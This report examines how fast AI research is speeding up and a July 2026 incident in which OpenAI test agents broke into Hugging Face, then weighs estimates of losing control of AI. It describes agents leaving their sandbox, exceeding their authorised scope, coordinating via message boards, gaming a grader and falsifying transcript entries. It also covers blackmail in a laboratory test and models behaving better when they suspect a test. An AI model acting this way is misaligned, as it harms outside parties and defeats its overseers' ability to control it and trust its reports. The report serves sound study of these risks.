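*nostalgebraist's Shortform* breaks the trend down by company. OpenAI's pace roughly doubled once, in 2024, and Anthropic's roughly doubled once, in late 2025. Many people credit coding agents for Anthropic's change, but nobody credited them for OpenAI's, because agents were not good enough in 2024. The pseudonymous nostalgebraist suspects that both changes came from large-scale reinforcement learning, which Anthropic adopted later. If so, both companies sped up by adopting another training technique, and AI's help in developing better AI may have had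 little to do with it.

### How much AI contributes to AI research

Anthropic says it is handing a growing share of AI development to AI. Its *When AI builds itself* adds that AI cannot yet design its own successor without people, and that it will not inevitably become able to. Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but more code does not mean proportionately more progress. METR's *Notes* include an argument that the eightfold figure implies that coding agents at least double a researcher's productivity. They also describe a test in which software project maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written code that passed automatic checks.

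Writing code is also only part of research. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested whether models can choose good experiments and draw the right conclusions from them. Its eight new research tasks include selecting training data and making models resist hostile prompts. The model under test describes an experiment in words, and a separate coding agent, the same one in every run, carries it out on a single chip. The model reads the results and decides what to try next until it has used 40 hours of computing. Twenty-four human experts worked under the same rules, at least two on each task, and the best human attempt served as the standard.

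A model's score measures how much less computing it needs than the expert to reach the same result. If the expert needs 40 hours and the model needs 20, the score is 2. Claude Opus 5.5, the best model tested, scored 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. The best models' scores have doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. This matters for the chip bottleneck because a developer whose AI chooses experiments twice as well gets the same result in half the time on the same hardware.

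The quality of the final results has improved much more slowly. Judged by their last submission, however long it took, models have doubled their performance relative to the experts every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration. Models now match an expert's result much sooner, but the margin by which they go on to beat it is growing at the same rate as before.

Jaffe and Sherburn also looked for original ideas and found that none of the models' 540 submissions contained a component that was not already in the literature. The experts' submissions contained none either, so the tasks may not give anyone much reason to invent. People were still better at judging whether a result was real. The strongest experts first measured how much scores varied by chance and later ignored any gain smaller than that, while Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment. Real research also seldom comes with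 a clear score to aim at. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, the score of an earlier model, Opus 5.0, fell from 1.12 to 0.54, although four tasks are too few to make that drop statistically significant.

They then put their trend into two existing forecasting models, stressing that the results are naive extrapolations. In one, the median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. In the other, by Cunningham and colleagues, better experiments made the loop self-sustaining for most plausible parameter values, but only if AI directed all the research. If people still received a third of research spending and experiments took more than about 30%, the loop was not self-sustaining for any plausible value. One 2024 estimate put salaries at about a third of the cost of training models, so automating the last part of the research may matter more than all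 the automation before it.

Trends like these are usually more reliable than estimates of any one model's capability. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's best-known measure, the time horizon, which rates a model by how long the tasks it can complete would take a person. The horizon's estimated doubling time never changed by more than 10%, but a consistent error in the human times could make a model's horizon 2.3 times too long or too short.

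### Mathematics, debugging and company results

In 2026 AI solved the Riemann hypothesis and the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. These results show that models can do more than repeat what people already know. But a computer cannot check most office work step by step, as it can a proof.

Even within AI research, models are much better at some tasks than at others. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the test results that developers publish with new models show that the models generally beat people given 8 to 40 hours to work on an optimisation problem, but solve few complex debugging problems.

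Productivity gains from AI in ordinary firms have been small. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2026 survey of more than 5,000 executives, nine in ten of whom reported that AI had had no effect on their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, they expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three. Models were far weaker for much of the three years surveyed, and executives may be poor judges of what is coming. Still, the survey supports Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about slow adoption. It is only weak evidence against a feedback loop, which could speed up inside a few AI companies without affecting productivity in other firms.

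### What each side expects next

People who expect an intelligence explosion think that the pace of 2026 will continue or speed up as AI takes over more of the research. According to overfeed.news's summary of his post, Pachocki wrote that an avalanche of pretraining advances could conceivably come as soon as 2027, and that further transformative abilities should appear at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70. Loss would take about five months to fall from 0.76 to 0.70 at the 2026 pace, and nearly three years at the old one. On TasteVal, another year of doubling every three months would raise the best score from 2.3 to about 37, while the older trend would raise it to about 4. A loss curve that flattened during 2027, or a best TasteVal score still below 10 that autumn, would count against a rapid take-off. In September 2026, OpenAI forecast fully automated AI research within 18 months, or by March 2028.

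Narayanan and Kapoor's gradual view implies that people will remain essential to AI research for longer and that firms' gains from AI will stay slow. A simple model in METR's notes forecasts 99% automation of AI research in about 2032, which puts it between the two camps. The strongest evidence against the gradual view would be a developer whose progress kept accelerating after it stopped adding people and chips. Large productivity gains across ordinary firms within a year or two would also count against it.

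No leading developer is likely to stop buying chips to test how much of the progress comes from AI, so outsiders have to estimate it from other evidence. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, warn that the capabilities relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure. Cunningham and colleagues ask developers to publish how fast their algorithms improve, how they divide research spending between people, experiments and running AI, and what share of technical advances AI produces. Anthropic gave METR unusual access to such evidence, but METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that the company redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations even for those who saw it.

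## Whether AI systems already act against human control

Rapid progress makes loss of control more likely only if capable systems act against the people in charge of them. In February 2026, most of the evidence that they do came from laboratories. Bengio and colleagues judged that AI systems showed early signs of the relevant capabilities, but not enough to cause loss of control. They also noted that models were getting better at distinguishing tests from real use. In July, a new scientific panel that advises the United Nations published a preliminary report. According to Rudaw, a Kurdish news outlet, the panel found that some systems had resisted attempts to shut them down, and that science could not guarantee that agents would follow instructions. The same month, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into another company's systems.

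### A message board nobody planned

The incident began on 8 May, during a training run, when OpenAI gave an agent a spreadsheet task that depended on online files but blocked its access to the internet. OpenAI's technical report says the company had not intended to set an impossible task. The agent kept looking for a solution, and tried and failed to break into an internal service that supplied agents with software packages. Four days later another agent, which needed a different file, used the same service to leave a note asking other agents for it. OpenAI meant the agents to work separately, but they all had access to this service. Other agents found notes there and added their own, using the service as a message board. By 26 May agents had reached the internet, partly by using information from the board.

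Around that time an internal team saw an agent using the board and accessing the internet. On 26 June agents in a cybersecurity test gained administrator powers over the package service. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day, and staff traced it to the test, but the on-call responders advised that the run didn't need to be stopped. On 4 July the agents' activity overwhelmed the service, and it went down. OpenAI then took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials, switched to a fresh copy and resumed testing on 7 July. The leaders responsible for incident response had not yet understood how much the agents were communicating.

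### The attack on Hugging Face

The test, called ExploitGym, asks an agent to break into a practice program through a specified weakness and bring back secret data as proof. Its creators estimate that 30–40% of the programs cannot be broken into that way. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reconstructs what happened next. Two METR researchers and one from the safety group Redwood Research wrote it after six days at OpenAI.

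OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents. On 8 July, one agent with an impossible task started a message board to ask for help, and within hours more than 50 agents were posting. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had joined and exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. About 95% of these agents ran on an unreleased research model, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model that OpenAI was testing without its usual cybersecurity safeguards.

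The agents soon worked out how to produce the right answer to any task without solving it. But they had read the paper describing the test, and concluded that a grader would check how they had got the answer. They therefore spent days looking for ways to make their cheating look legitimate. One agent with a large computing budget sent hundreds of assignments to others. OpenAI was not running the check, so the agents could have got a perfect score by handing in the answers they had found on the first night.

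Some agents identified Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, as a possible source of information about the grader. On 10 July one of them found working Hugging Face credentials that users had left exposed online. Early the next day it found a way to make the company's servers disclose private data, and hundreds of agents dropped other projects to join the attack. About 700 took part. OpenAI says they ran code on 41 components of Hugging Face's live systems, downloaded four private code repositories and gained the equivalent of administrator powers over one cluster of computers.

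### What the agents were after

METR used AI to classify the reasons that 100 agents gave in their written reasoning as they joined the attack, during the hour when most agents joined. An agent could give several reasons.

| Reason | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learning how the grader worked, or gaining access to it | 97 |
| Finding solutions or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Gaining credentials or computing infrastructure to share | 66 |
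| Exploring to see what turned up | 44 |
| Carrying out another agent's assignment | 25 |
| Resetting the practice program | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

About 60% of them were motivated mainly by the grader, and about 30% by finding solutions or earlier attempts. METR did not have time to check these classifications closely, but the ranking is plausible because many agents were already confident that their task had no solution to steal.

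The agents often wrote that the attack was outside their task. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Some expressed ethical hesitation, but METR found that this very rarely changed what they did. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% soon joined in.

The agents also falsified records. At least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts that METR examined contain entries showing a different command from the one that ran. All the cases METR found were small and obvious tests. The agents wrote that they wanted to fool the automatic grader, and Greenblatt (2026) says they only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. In a typical example of the most severe cases he found, an agent submitted malicious code with a misleading description. The findings are somewhat reassuring about the agents' motives but less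 so about their ability to deceive people, because a falsified record can mislead a human supervisor as well as a grader.

OpenAI restricted the investigation to seven questions and, in practice, to one week of activity. It could redact any non-public information, and the investigators could not run the research model themselves. They had too much text to read, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack. METR warns that the analysis may have made the agents look more innocent and better organised than they were.

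### How it ended

Around 01:30 on 12 July a large share of the agents stopped at once, including all 11 that METR identified as the attack's main coordinators. METR does not know why, but thinks an outside process probably ended their runs. The next day Hugging Face locked out the rest. METR quotes three agents that noticed they had lost access. Two decided to wait, and one reported to the board that the credential no longer worked.

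Meanwhile, the agents had turned back to OpenAI's own systems. They had administrator permissions on a cluster of its computers by 19 July, when OpenAI detected suspicious activity. Hugging Face had publicly disclosed a break-in three days earlier. On 20 July, OpenAI connected the suspicious activity to the break-in, informed Hugging Face and began containment. It disclosed the incident the next day, and later deactivated and encrypted the research model.

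### The UN panel's reading

In September the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, whose 40 members the UN General Assembly appointed, published a brief on the incident, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*. The panel calls the incident one of the clearest real-world warnings yet of one route to loss of control, in which capable agents pursue goals that conflict with human intentions. The panel's co-chair, Yoshua Bengio, also led the February report, and the brief uses the same three conditions. In the panel's announcement, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026), Bengio says all three came together "in a real system, not a laboratory". The brief therefore adds evidence about the conditions but is not an independent endorsement of them.

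The panel's immediate lesson is that OpenAI overlooked basic security practices and that safeguards are improving more slowly than capabilities. Weak security explains how the agents got out. To explain why they tried, the panel looks to training, which can teach systems to earn a reward without doing the task (reward hacking) or to interfere with the process that awards it (reward tampering).

OpenAI's account gives this some support. OpenAI trained the research model while agents had the first message board and unintended internet access. If using them ever helped an agent score well, training would have reinforced the habit. OpenAI has not shown that this happened, and METR's agreement with the company excluded how the behaviour arose in training. The panel goes a little further than the evidence when it says that training can lead agents to adopt "goals of their own". These agents mostly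 tried to pass OpenAI's test, which is close to what OpenAI trained them to do.

The panel does not estimate the probability or timing of severe loss of control. It says that stopping these agents does not show that people could stop more capable ones, but it does not predict that they will fail. It defines loss of control more loosely than Bengio and colleagues did in February, as a situation in which people "cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop" an autonomous system. By that definition, OpenAI arguably lost control for part of July without knowing it. Under the February definition it did not, because regaining control was neither impossible nor extremely costly. The incident looks like what Stix and colleagues call a deviation, though a much larger one than a deleted database.

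### A security failure or the predicted mechanism

Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, object that the panel presents a company's failings as mysterious machine behaviour. In their view, the system did exactly what OpenAI built it to do. They argue that harmful shortcuts are the logical result when a developer gives agents a fixed goal, removes the legitimate ways to reach it and barely enforces the rules. They want to hold the company liable, which doesn't require taking a position on human extinction. LeCun similarly complains about badly designed sandboxes.

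Much of the record supports them. Staff investigated an alert on 27 June and let the run continue. Many agents shared one credential, and OpenAI restarted the tests three days after the package service went down. Even a careful company might have missed the previously unknown flaws that the agents exploited in the service, but it would probably have stopped the tests in June and worked out what the agents were doing.

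The claim that the system did exactly what OpenAI built it to do is less convincing. The instructions allowed agents to use one weakness in one practice program and told them that any other approach would fail. An agent that seeks a good score by means its instructions forbid shows reward misspecification. Tucker and colleagues describe the mechanism that people worried about loss of control had predicted, and then blame the company for it. OpenAI can be responsible for the behaviour even if researchers still need to explain it.

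When OpenAI switched to a fresh copy of the package service on 6 July, it erased the messages on the old board. By the end of 8 July, agents in the new tests had built at least two more boards. This also suggests that the problem was not only in the agents' environment, although OpenAI had left them another shared space where they could build boards.

Tucker and colleagues also warn against treating an agent's written reasoning as evidence of what it intends, since a language model produces whatever text is plausible given its training and the situation. METR's count of 700 attackers is based on what the agents did, so the warning matters more for the idea that they acted out of loyalty to one another, which is an interpretation of what they wrote. One researcher pointed out that agents had learned in training to collaborate in certain cases, which could explain the behaviour without loyalty.

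The match with the predicted mechanism is also incomplete. Under instrumental convergence, we would expect agents to gather resources and try to stay switched on. The agents did gather resources, since 66 of the 100 in METR's sample mentioned credentials or infrastructure. But many risked or gave up their own runs to learn more about the grader for other agents. An agent that wants only to pass a test has little reason to keep running once it expects to fail. One agent with a very large remaining budget worried about giving up its chance at the task, but agreed to stop because it thought its score was probably already lost.

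The agent that coordinated much of the cheating sent other agents to look for a link between Hugging Face's computers and the test. When they found none, it seems to have stopped pursuing the idea, though its run also ended soon afterwards. For these agents, power was useful only if it might improve a score. This fits Thorstad's point that seeking some power is very different from seeking enough to disempower everyone. Their behaviour is less reassuring about agents with open-ended goals, such as making as much money as possible, because more resources would nearly always help them.

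The two readings differ most in their predictions. If the incident was an ordinary security failure, better security should prevent the next one. The outside investigators doubt that better security will be enough as agents improve, according to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026). Kapoor and Narayanan now share that doubt about existing methods.

Other companies have had similar incidents. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that Anthropic has described agents escaping their sandboxes to cheat on tasks, and that METR has documented dozens more incidents across the major AI companies. Seeing the same behaviour at developers with different security teams makes a common cause in training more plausible, though shared poor security habits could also explain it.

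### What laboratory tests add

An incident shows that something can happen, but not how often. In a laboratory, researchers can repeat the same situation hundreds of times and compare models. For example, they can put several models in a deliberately weakened sandbox and count how often each uses credentials or files from outside it.

A low count can still mislead, because a model that suspects a test may behave better than it would in real use. Suppose a model is put through 1,000 scenarios, suspects a test in 950 of them and breaks the rules in 30, or 3%. If suspicion makes no difference to its behaviour, it would also break the rules about 3% of the time in real use. If it breaks the rules only when it suspects nothing, all 30 cases fall among the other 50 scenarios, which suggests a rate of about 60% in real use.

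There is some evidence that models behave better when they suspect they are being tested. In *Agentic Misalignment*, Lynch and colleagues (2025) gave Claude Opus 4, an older Anthropic model, control of a fictional company's email. The emails showed that an executive was having an affair and was about to shut the model down. The model blackmailed him in 55% of the runs in which it wrote that the situation was real, but in only 6.5% of those in which it wrote that it was in a test. The runs may have differed in other ways, so the comparison does not prove that suspicion caused the better behaviour.

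*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) criticises research on AI "scheming", the covert pursuit of misaligned goals, by comparing it with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. The ape research produced striking anecdotes, such as that of a chimpanzee who signed "water" and "bird" at the sight of a swan. But when the psychologist Herbert Terrace studied film of another chimpanzee, Nim, he found that many of Nim's signs repeated what the trainers had just signed. Summerfield and colleagues argue that researchers who study scheming likewise rely on anecdotes, often lack proper control conditions and a clear theory, and describe models in terms that assume human motives. If a scenario makes blackmail the obvious next step, a model that writes it may only be completing the story.

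Lynch and colleagues answer the complaint about anecdotes by reporting rates over many runs, but their scenario is still open to the objection about stories. The July incident is much less open to it, because nobody wrote a script for the agents to break into a company, their instructions ruled out such shortcuts, and the company was real. However, the incident has no control group. Running the same research model on ExploitGym with only solvable tasks would show how much of the behaviour came from setting impossible ones. METR could not do this without access to the model, and some of its most memorable findings are still excerpts that an AI picked out of very long transcripts.

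More generally, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI warns that agents are becoming harder to monitor as they grow more capable.

### The three conditions against this evidence

Capability, the first of the three conditions that Bengio and colleagues set for loss of control, has advanced since February. The agents carried out plans over several days, divided the work and broke into a company's live systems. They were much worse at understanding their own situation, spending most of their effort on a check that did not exist and confidently predicting crashes that never came. During the week that METR studied, the agents found no general way to fool the grader. An agent could pass its notes to a successor, but that is very different from copying its own model to computers beyond OpenAI's reach, which would have made the model much harder to switch off. In a later review, METR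 agreed that Anthropic's models posed a low risk of catastrophe, mainly because their capabilities were limited.

There is now strong evidence that agents will break rules they can state correctly, and harm outsiders, to do well on a task. The evidence is much weaker for the harmful propensities that a catastrophe would require. The agents in METR's account seldom tried to deceive people, and those that lost access to Hugging Face did not fight to regain it. Some systems have resisted shutdown in laboratories, but those results are subject to the doubts about contrived scenarios. METR's remit did not cover whether the July agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

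The environment clearly allowed harm, but it was unusual. OpenAI had turned off safeguards it uses for customers, and says its production systems would have recognised the attack as unsafe. The agents could also reach only certain kinds of targets, and a website for AI models is less critical than a power grid. But Hugging Face had no say in how OpenAI ran its tests. It became part of the agents' environment because it was on the internet and some of its users had left their credentials exposed. The same could be true of an organisation that has never bought an AI agent.

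## Whether the probability can be estimated

An organisation would normally start by asking how likely other people's AI agents are to harm it. For severe loss of control, published estimates range from almost 0 to almost 100%. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) contrasts the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI at 99%, with LeCun, who thinks it is effectively zero.

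### Frequencies, models and judgement

Probabilities usually come from how often something has happened, from a model of what would cause it, or from the judgement of people who know the field. Car insurers use past frequencies. Narayanan and Kapoor, in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), suggest that an insurer's estimate might vary by 20% depending on which past accidents it counts, a variation small enough for the insurer's purposes.

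Nobody can count losses of control in this way, because neither the bounded nor the strict kind has ever happened. Forecasters have tried using other events instead, such as animal extinctions, the Industrial Revolution and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor object that none of these helps predict whether anyone will build superintelligence or lose control of it.

Smaller AI failures, such as deleted databases, have been recorded, and scientists can sometimes use the frequency of small events to estimate the frequency of large ones. Astronomers have observed thousands of small asteroid impacts and know how the frequency falls as the energy rises, so they can estimate the odds of an impact far larger than any they have seen. This works because the same physics governs asteroids of every size. Nobody knows of a similar rule that connects small AI failures with catastrophes.

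That leaves causal models and expert judgement, which overlap. Carlsmith's six-step calculation is a causal model, but its probabilities are his own judgements.

### The surveys of 2022 and 2023

In autumn 2023 the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports their answers to several versions of the question.

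| Outcome the researchers judged | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| An extremely bad long-run result, such as extinction, assuming that high-level machine intelligence exists | 2,704 | 5% | 9% |
| AI advances cause human extinction, or disempowerment that is about as severe and permanent | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| The same, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
| People's inability to control advanced AI causes the same outcome | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |

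The last outcome is a special case of the second, since any extinction caused by failing to control AI is also caused by AI advances. It therefore cannot be more likely, yet its median is twice as high. Each researcher saw only one of the three extinction questions, so nobody contradicted themselves. The 2022 survey produced the same two medians. Naming a mechanism seems to have made the outcome easier to imagine. The means are far above the medians because a minority gave very high answers, so a headline could report either 5% or 19% from the same survey.

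Wording also affects forecasts of when high-level machine intelligence, which can outperform people at every task, might arrive. Answers from researchers who gave a probability for each year on a list implied a 50% chance within 34 years, compared with 17 years for those who were given probabilities and asked for the years.

From June to October 2022, 169 people tried to persuade one another in the Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Some were experts on particular risks, and others were "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-range predictions. The AI experts' median estimate of the probability of human extinction from AI by 2100 was 3%, and the middle half of their estimates ran from 0.25% to 12%. The superforecasters' median was 0.38%.

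The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored both groups on 38 questions whose answers were known by mid-2025 and found them about equally accurate overall. Their track records therefore give no reason to prefer either estimate, 3% or 0.38%.

### The panels of 2025 and 2026

The newer panels considered different outcomes. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues consulted 272 experts between September and November 2025. They used the Delphi method, in which people answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and then revise their answers. For each risk they knew about, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm. The top level, "catastrophic", meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to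 things such as democracy.

The experts gave misalignment an average 9% chance of causing catastrophic harm within five years if governments and organisations take pragmatic precautions, and a chance 8 points higher without new precautions. They put all 24 risks in the study, including false information and invasion of privacy, above 5% even with precautions. If the risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe in five years would be over 70%. Saeri and colleagues warn that the risks are probably correlated and that nobody assessed their combined probability. People who have to divide 100 points among five boxes may also be reluctant to leave the last one almost empty.

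The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a survey of experts that ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026, just before the attack on Hugging Face. The experts answered questions about an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the people alive within five years. They answered for two scenarios, one of slow progress, in which AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, and one of rapid progress, in which it matches or surpasses the best people at cognitive and physical work.

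| Median expert's probability | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The Delphi panel's 9% within five years does not necessarily contradict the 1% by 2030, because the thresholds are very different. The 1% is for an event that kills a tenth of humanity, or over 800 million people, whereas the Delphi study would count a $100 billion loss with no deaths as catastrophic. The Delphi figure is also a mean and the other a median. When the Forecasting Research Institute lowered its threshold to 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage, the median expert gave an AI-driven event a 62% chance by 2050. The forecasters most often expected such an event to come from errors in critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks, which need not involve loss of control.

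Experts' overall estimates differ partly because they disagree about how fast AI will progress, and so about how likely each world is. If one expert gives rapid progress a 25% chance and another gives it 75% (invented weights, ignoring intermediate speeds), the table implies overall estimates of 4% and 8% by 2100. Forecasts of speed also vary widely. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that a quarter of the experts in a 2025 survey gave AI an 81% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem by 2040, while another quarter gave it only 30%. AI's solution of one such problem, Navier–Stokes, supports the first group's view of AI's mathematical ability, but not necessarily its views on catastrophe.

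### Individual estimates and selected audiences

In an interview published on 16 November 2026, Christiano said that an AI takeover was "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk over the next year". *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he was speaking as a private citizen, not for OpenAI's board. He thought the risk would be significantly higher if developers raced ahead without precautions. He also put the chance of superintelligence within the year at perhaps one in three unless the industry slowed down. If a takeover would require superintelligence, the two figures imply a risk of roughly 30% once it exists. Someone who rejects the 10% figure may therefore disagree about how soon superintelligence will arrive, how dangerous it would be, or both.

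Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has given a range of 10% to 25%. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, describes this as the probability that AI destroys humanity. But *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) quotes Amodei as saying that "something goes really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization". His wording could include disasters that most people would survive, and it sets no date. His estimate is much less alarming than Christiano's, although the numbers are similar.

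The choice of respondents can matter even more than the wording. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a survey of the audience at a Harvard event, which adapted a question that AI researchers had answered with a median of 5%. Before the event, the audience's median answer was in the 40% to 60% band. People who choose to attend a talk about existential risk are probably more worried than most. But the organisers had also added the word "unimpeded" to the question and offered bands instead of a free choice of number, and AI had advanced a great deal since 2023, so the choice of respondents may not explain the whole gap.

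AI researchers are a selected group too. People who expect AI to change the world are more likely to go into the field, which could make their estimates of both its benefits and its dangers too high. But *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* finds that many AI experts have had little exposure to the central ideas of AI safety. Some may give low estimates because they have never considered the arguments.

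### Eight weeks of argument

If ignorance of the other side's arguments explained the disagreement, discussion should reduce it. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes an attempt to reduce it through discussion in April and May 2023. Eleven sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, worked with eleven people who were concerned about AI, all experts in the subject. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31.

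The sceptics' median probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 was 0.10% at the start and 0.12% at the end. The concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding explains little of the gap. Different expectations about whether powerful AI will arrive also explain little of it, because the sceptics gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant domains, and the concerned group gave 88%.

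The two groups disagreed about what would happen next. The sceptics expected the world to change slowly and thought that killing every living person would remain difficult even for advanced AI. The concerned group compared AI with the arrival of humans, which often drove large mammals to extinction. It expected AI to replace people as the main force shaping the future in 2045, while the sceptics expected this in 2450. The groups gave similar chances, 40% and 30%, to a broader set of bad outcomes over the next thousand years, including large falls in population or wellbeing. That near-agreement is of little use to an organisation planning for the next ten years.

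The groups also looked for events before 2030 that would change their minds. One of the best questions they found was whether an evaluator such as METR would find that AI could copy itself and avoid shutdown, but the answer would close only about 5% of the gap between the groups on average. The sceptics wanted real demonstrations of dangerous abilities and gave less weight to theoretical arguments with many steps. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face provided some evidence of this kind, but it did not show AI copying itself or resisting shutdown.

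### A fault tree for loss of control

In June 2026, a quantitative risk assessment gave a much more precise-looking estimate of a 12.8% chance that people will lose control of advanced AI by 2070, with a 90% interval from 11.3% to 14.4%. It uses a bow-tie diagram, which puts the unwanted event in the middle, the threats that could cause it on the left and its consequences on the right. Barriers on the left prevent the event, and barriers on the right limit the damage.

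A fault tree then turns the left side into arithmetic. The assessment gives six threats a starting probability and multiplies each by the chance that every barrier against it fails. For runaway self-improvement, the threat has a 15% chance of arising. The chance of failure is 60% for sandboxes, 40% for limits on computing power and 45% for alignment techniques. That gives

0.15 × 0.60 × 0.40 × 0.45 = 1.6%

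The other paths include deceptive systems, failed off-switches and malicious use. With the central value for every input, the six paths add up to 12.4%. The published median comes from a simulation that repeats the sum 1,000 times, drawing each input at random from a range around its central value.

The inputs are mostly other people's judgements. The 15% draws on Carlsmith's report, an estimate by the philosopher Toby Ord and the AI Impacts survey, none of which gives that figure for that threat. The 60% for sandboxes relies partly on online accounts of a role-playing game in which one person plays a confined AI and tries to talk another into releasing it. For many other inputs, the appendix states that the literature contains no matching number and that the value is an inference. The assessment treats agreement with expert estimates as support for its result, but its inputs came from the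 same kind of estimates, so the agreement is partly circular.

The narrow interval is misleading too. The simulation draws each input separately, so high draws tend to cancel out low ones. When the assessment moved all six starting probabilities together to the low or high ends of their ranges, the estimate ranged from 8.2% to 17.9%. The simulation also assumes that barriers fail independently. An AI that can deceive its monitors can probably pass its safety tests as well, so one failure makes another more likely. If the barriers on each path failed together as often as their individual failure rates allow, the same central inputs would add up to about 38%.

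The choice of average can change the result just as much. If one expert says 10% and another 0.1%, the ordinary average is about 5%, but the geometric mean, the square root of their product, is 1%. Bates, in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, argues that means are misleading when the inputs to a chain of probabilities are uncertain by several orders of magnitude. His model gives a best estimate of 1.6%. Even if an organisation doesn't believe the total, a fault tree is still a good way to find out which barriers it relies on and whether one failure could defeat several of them.

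### Whether to use the numbers at all

Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that these probabilities are too unreliable for public policy. They argue that forecasters who lack a record of similar events or a tested model are guessing, and that giving the guess as a percentage makes it look more reliable than it is. A good record on other questions does not help much either. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, but the second never reports less than 1%. On one standard scoring rule, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to be 95% sure that the first would score better. If a forecaster says 1% when the true probability is one in a million, the error could therefore remain undetected indefinitely.

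They also suspect that the errors tend to make the estimates too high. The same scoring rule imposes an infinite penalty on anyone who gives zero probability to something that then happens, so an unsure forecaster has a reason to give a higher number. This may explain some of the high figures from forecasters whose work is scored, but it explains less about the figures researchers give in interviews.

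They object mainly to governments using forecasts, because governments have to justify restrictions to the people they restrict. They accept that forecasts may help companies and other private decision-makers. A company that uses a forecast still has to allow for the guesswork behind it.

The usual reply is that refusing to give a number doesn't avoid the question. The UN's scientific panel gave none, but the governments it advises still have to decide what to do. *Big bang, low bar* points out that the engineers who warned against launching the space shuttle *Challenger* had no large statistical trials to rely on. When doing nothing is one of the options, people have to work with rough probabilities. A firm that rejects a precaution because the risk is too uncertain has acted as if the probability were too low to justify the cost.

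This reply is right, but the firm's decision implies only that the probability lies below some level, which could be 0.01% or 20% depending on the cost of the precaution and the size of the loss. Narayanan and Kapoor can also answer that some policies make sense across a wide range of probabilities, so nobody has to pick a single probability. Hickman (2024), in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, asks which range they have in mind and notes that calling a risk "negligible" is also an estimate, but a vaguer one.

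Hickman argues that numbers make disagreements easier to examine, and one of her examples supports this by accident. She imagines a sceptic who puts the risk of an AI catastrophe at one in a million, but would raise it to one in a thousand after a certain AI-enabled cyberattack, which the sceptic thinks is 1% likely. These figures are inconsistent, because a 1% chance of a one-in-a-thousand risk is already one in 100,000, ten times the starting figure. Nobody could have spotted the mistake if the sceptic had only said "very unlikely".

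A single number still doesn't show how much evidence supports it. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, explains this with a six-sided die of which you have seen only three sides, one with a star and two blank. You might put the probability of rolling a star at 1/3, the share among the sides you have seen. But you have firm evidence for only one star in six, which Lohn calls a *belief* of 1/6. Up to four sides could have stars, so the *plausibility* is 4/6, and the gap between belief and plausibility measures your ignorance.

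A 25% estimate of the chance of catastrophe could come from strong evidence or from almost none, if in either case three-quarters of the evidence points against catastrophe. Lohn recommends asking experts separately how strong the evidence is for a catastrophe and how strong it is against one. The answers are still judgements, but an organisation would at least learn whether further research could change them.

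### When the argument for safety is wrong

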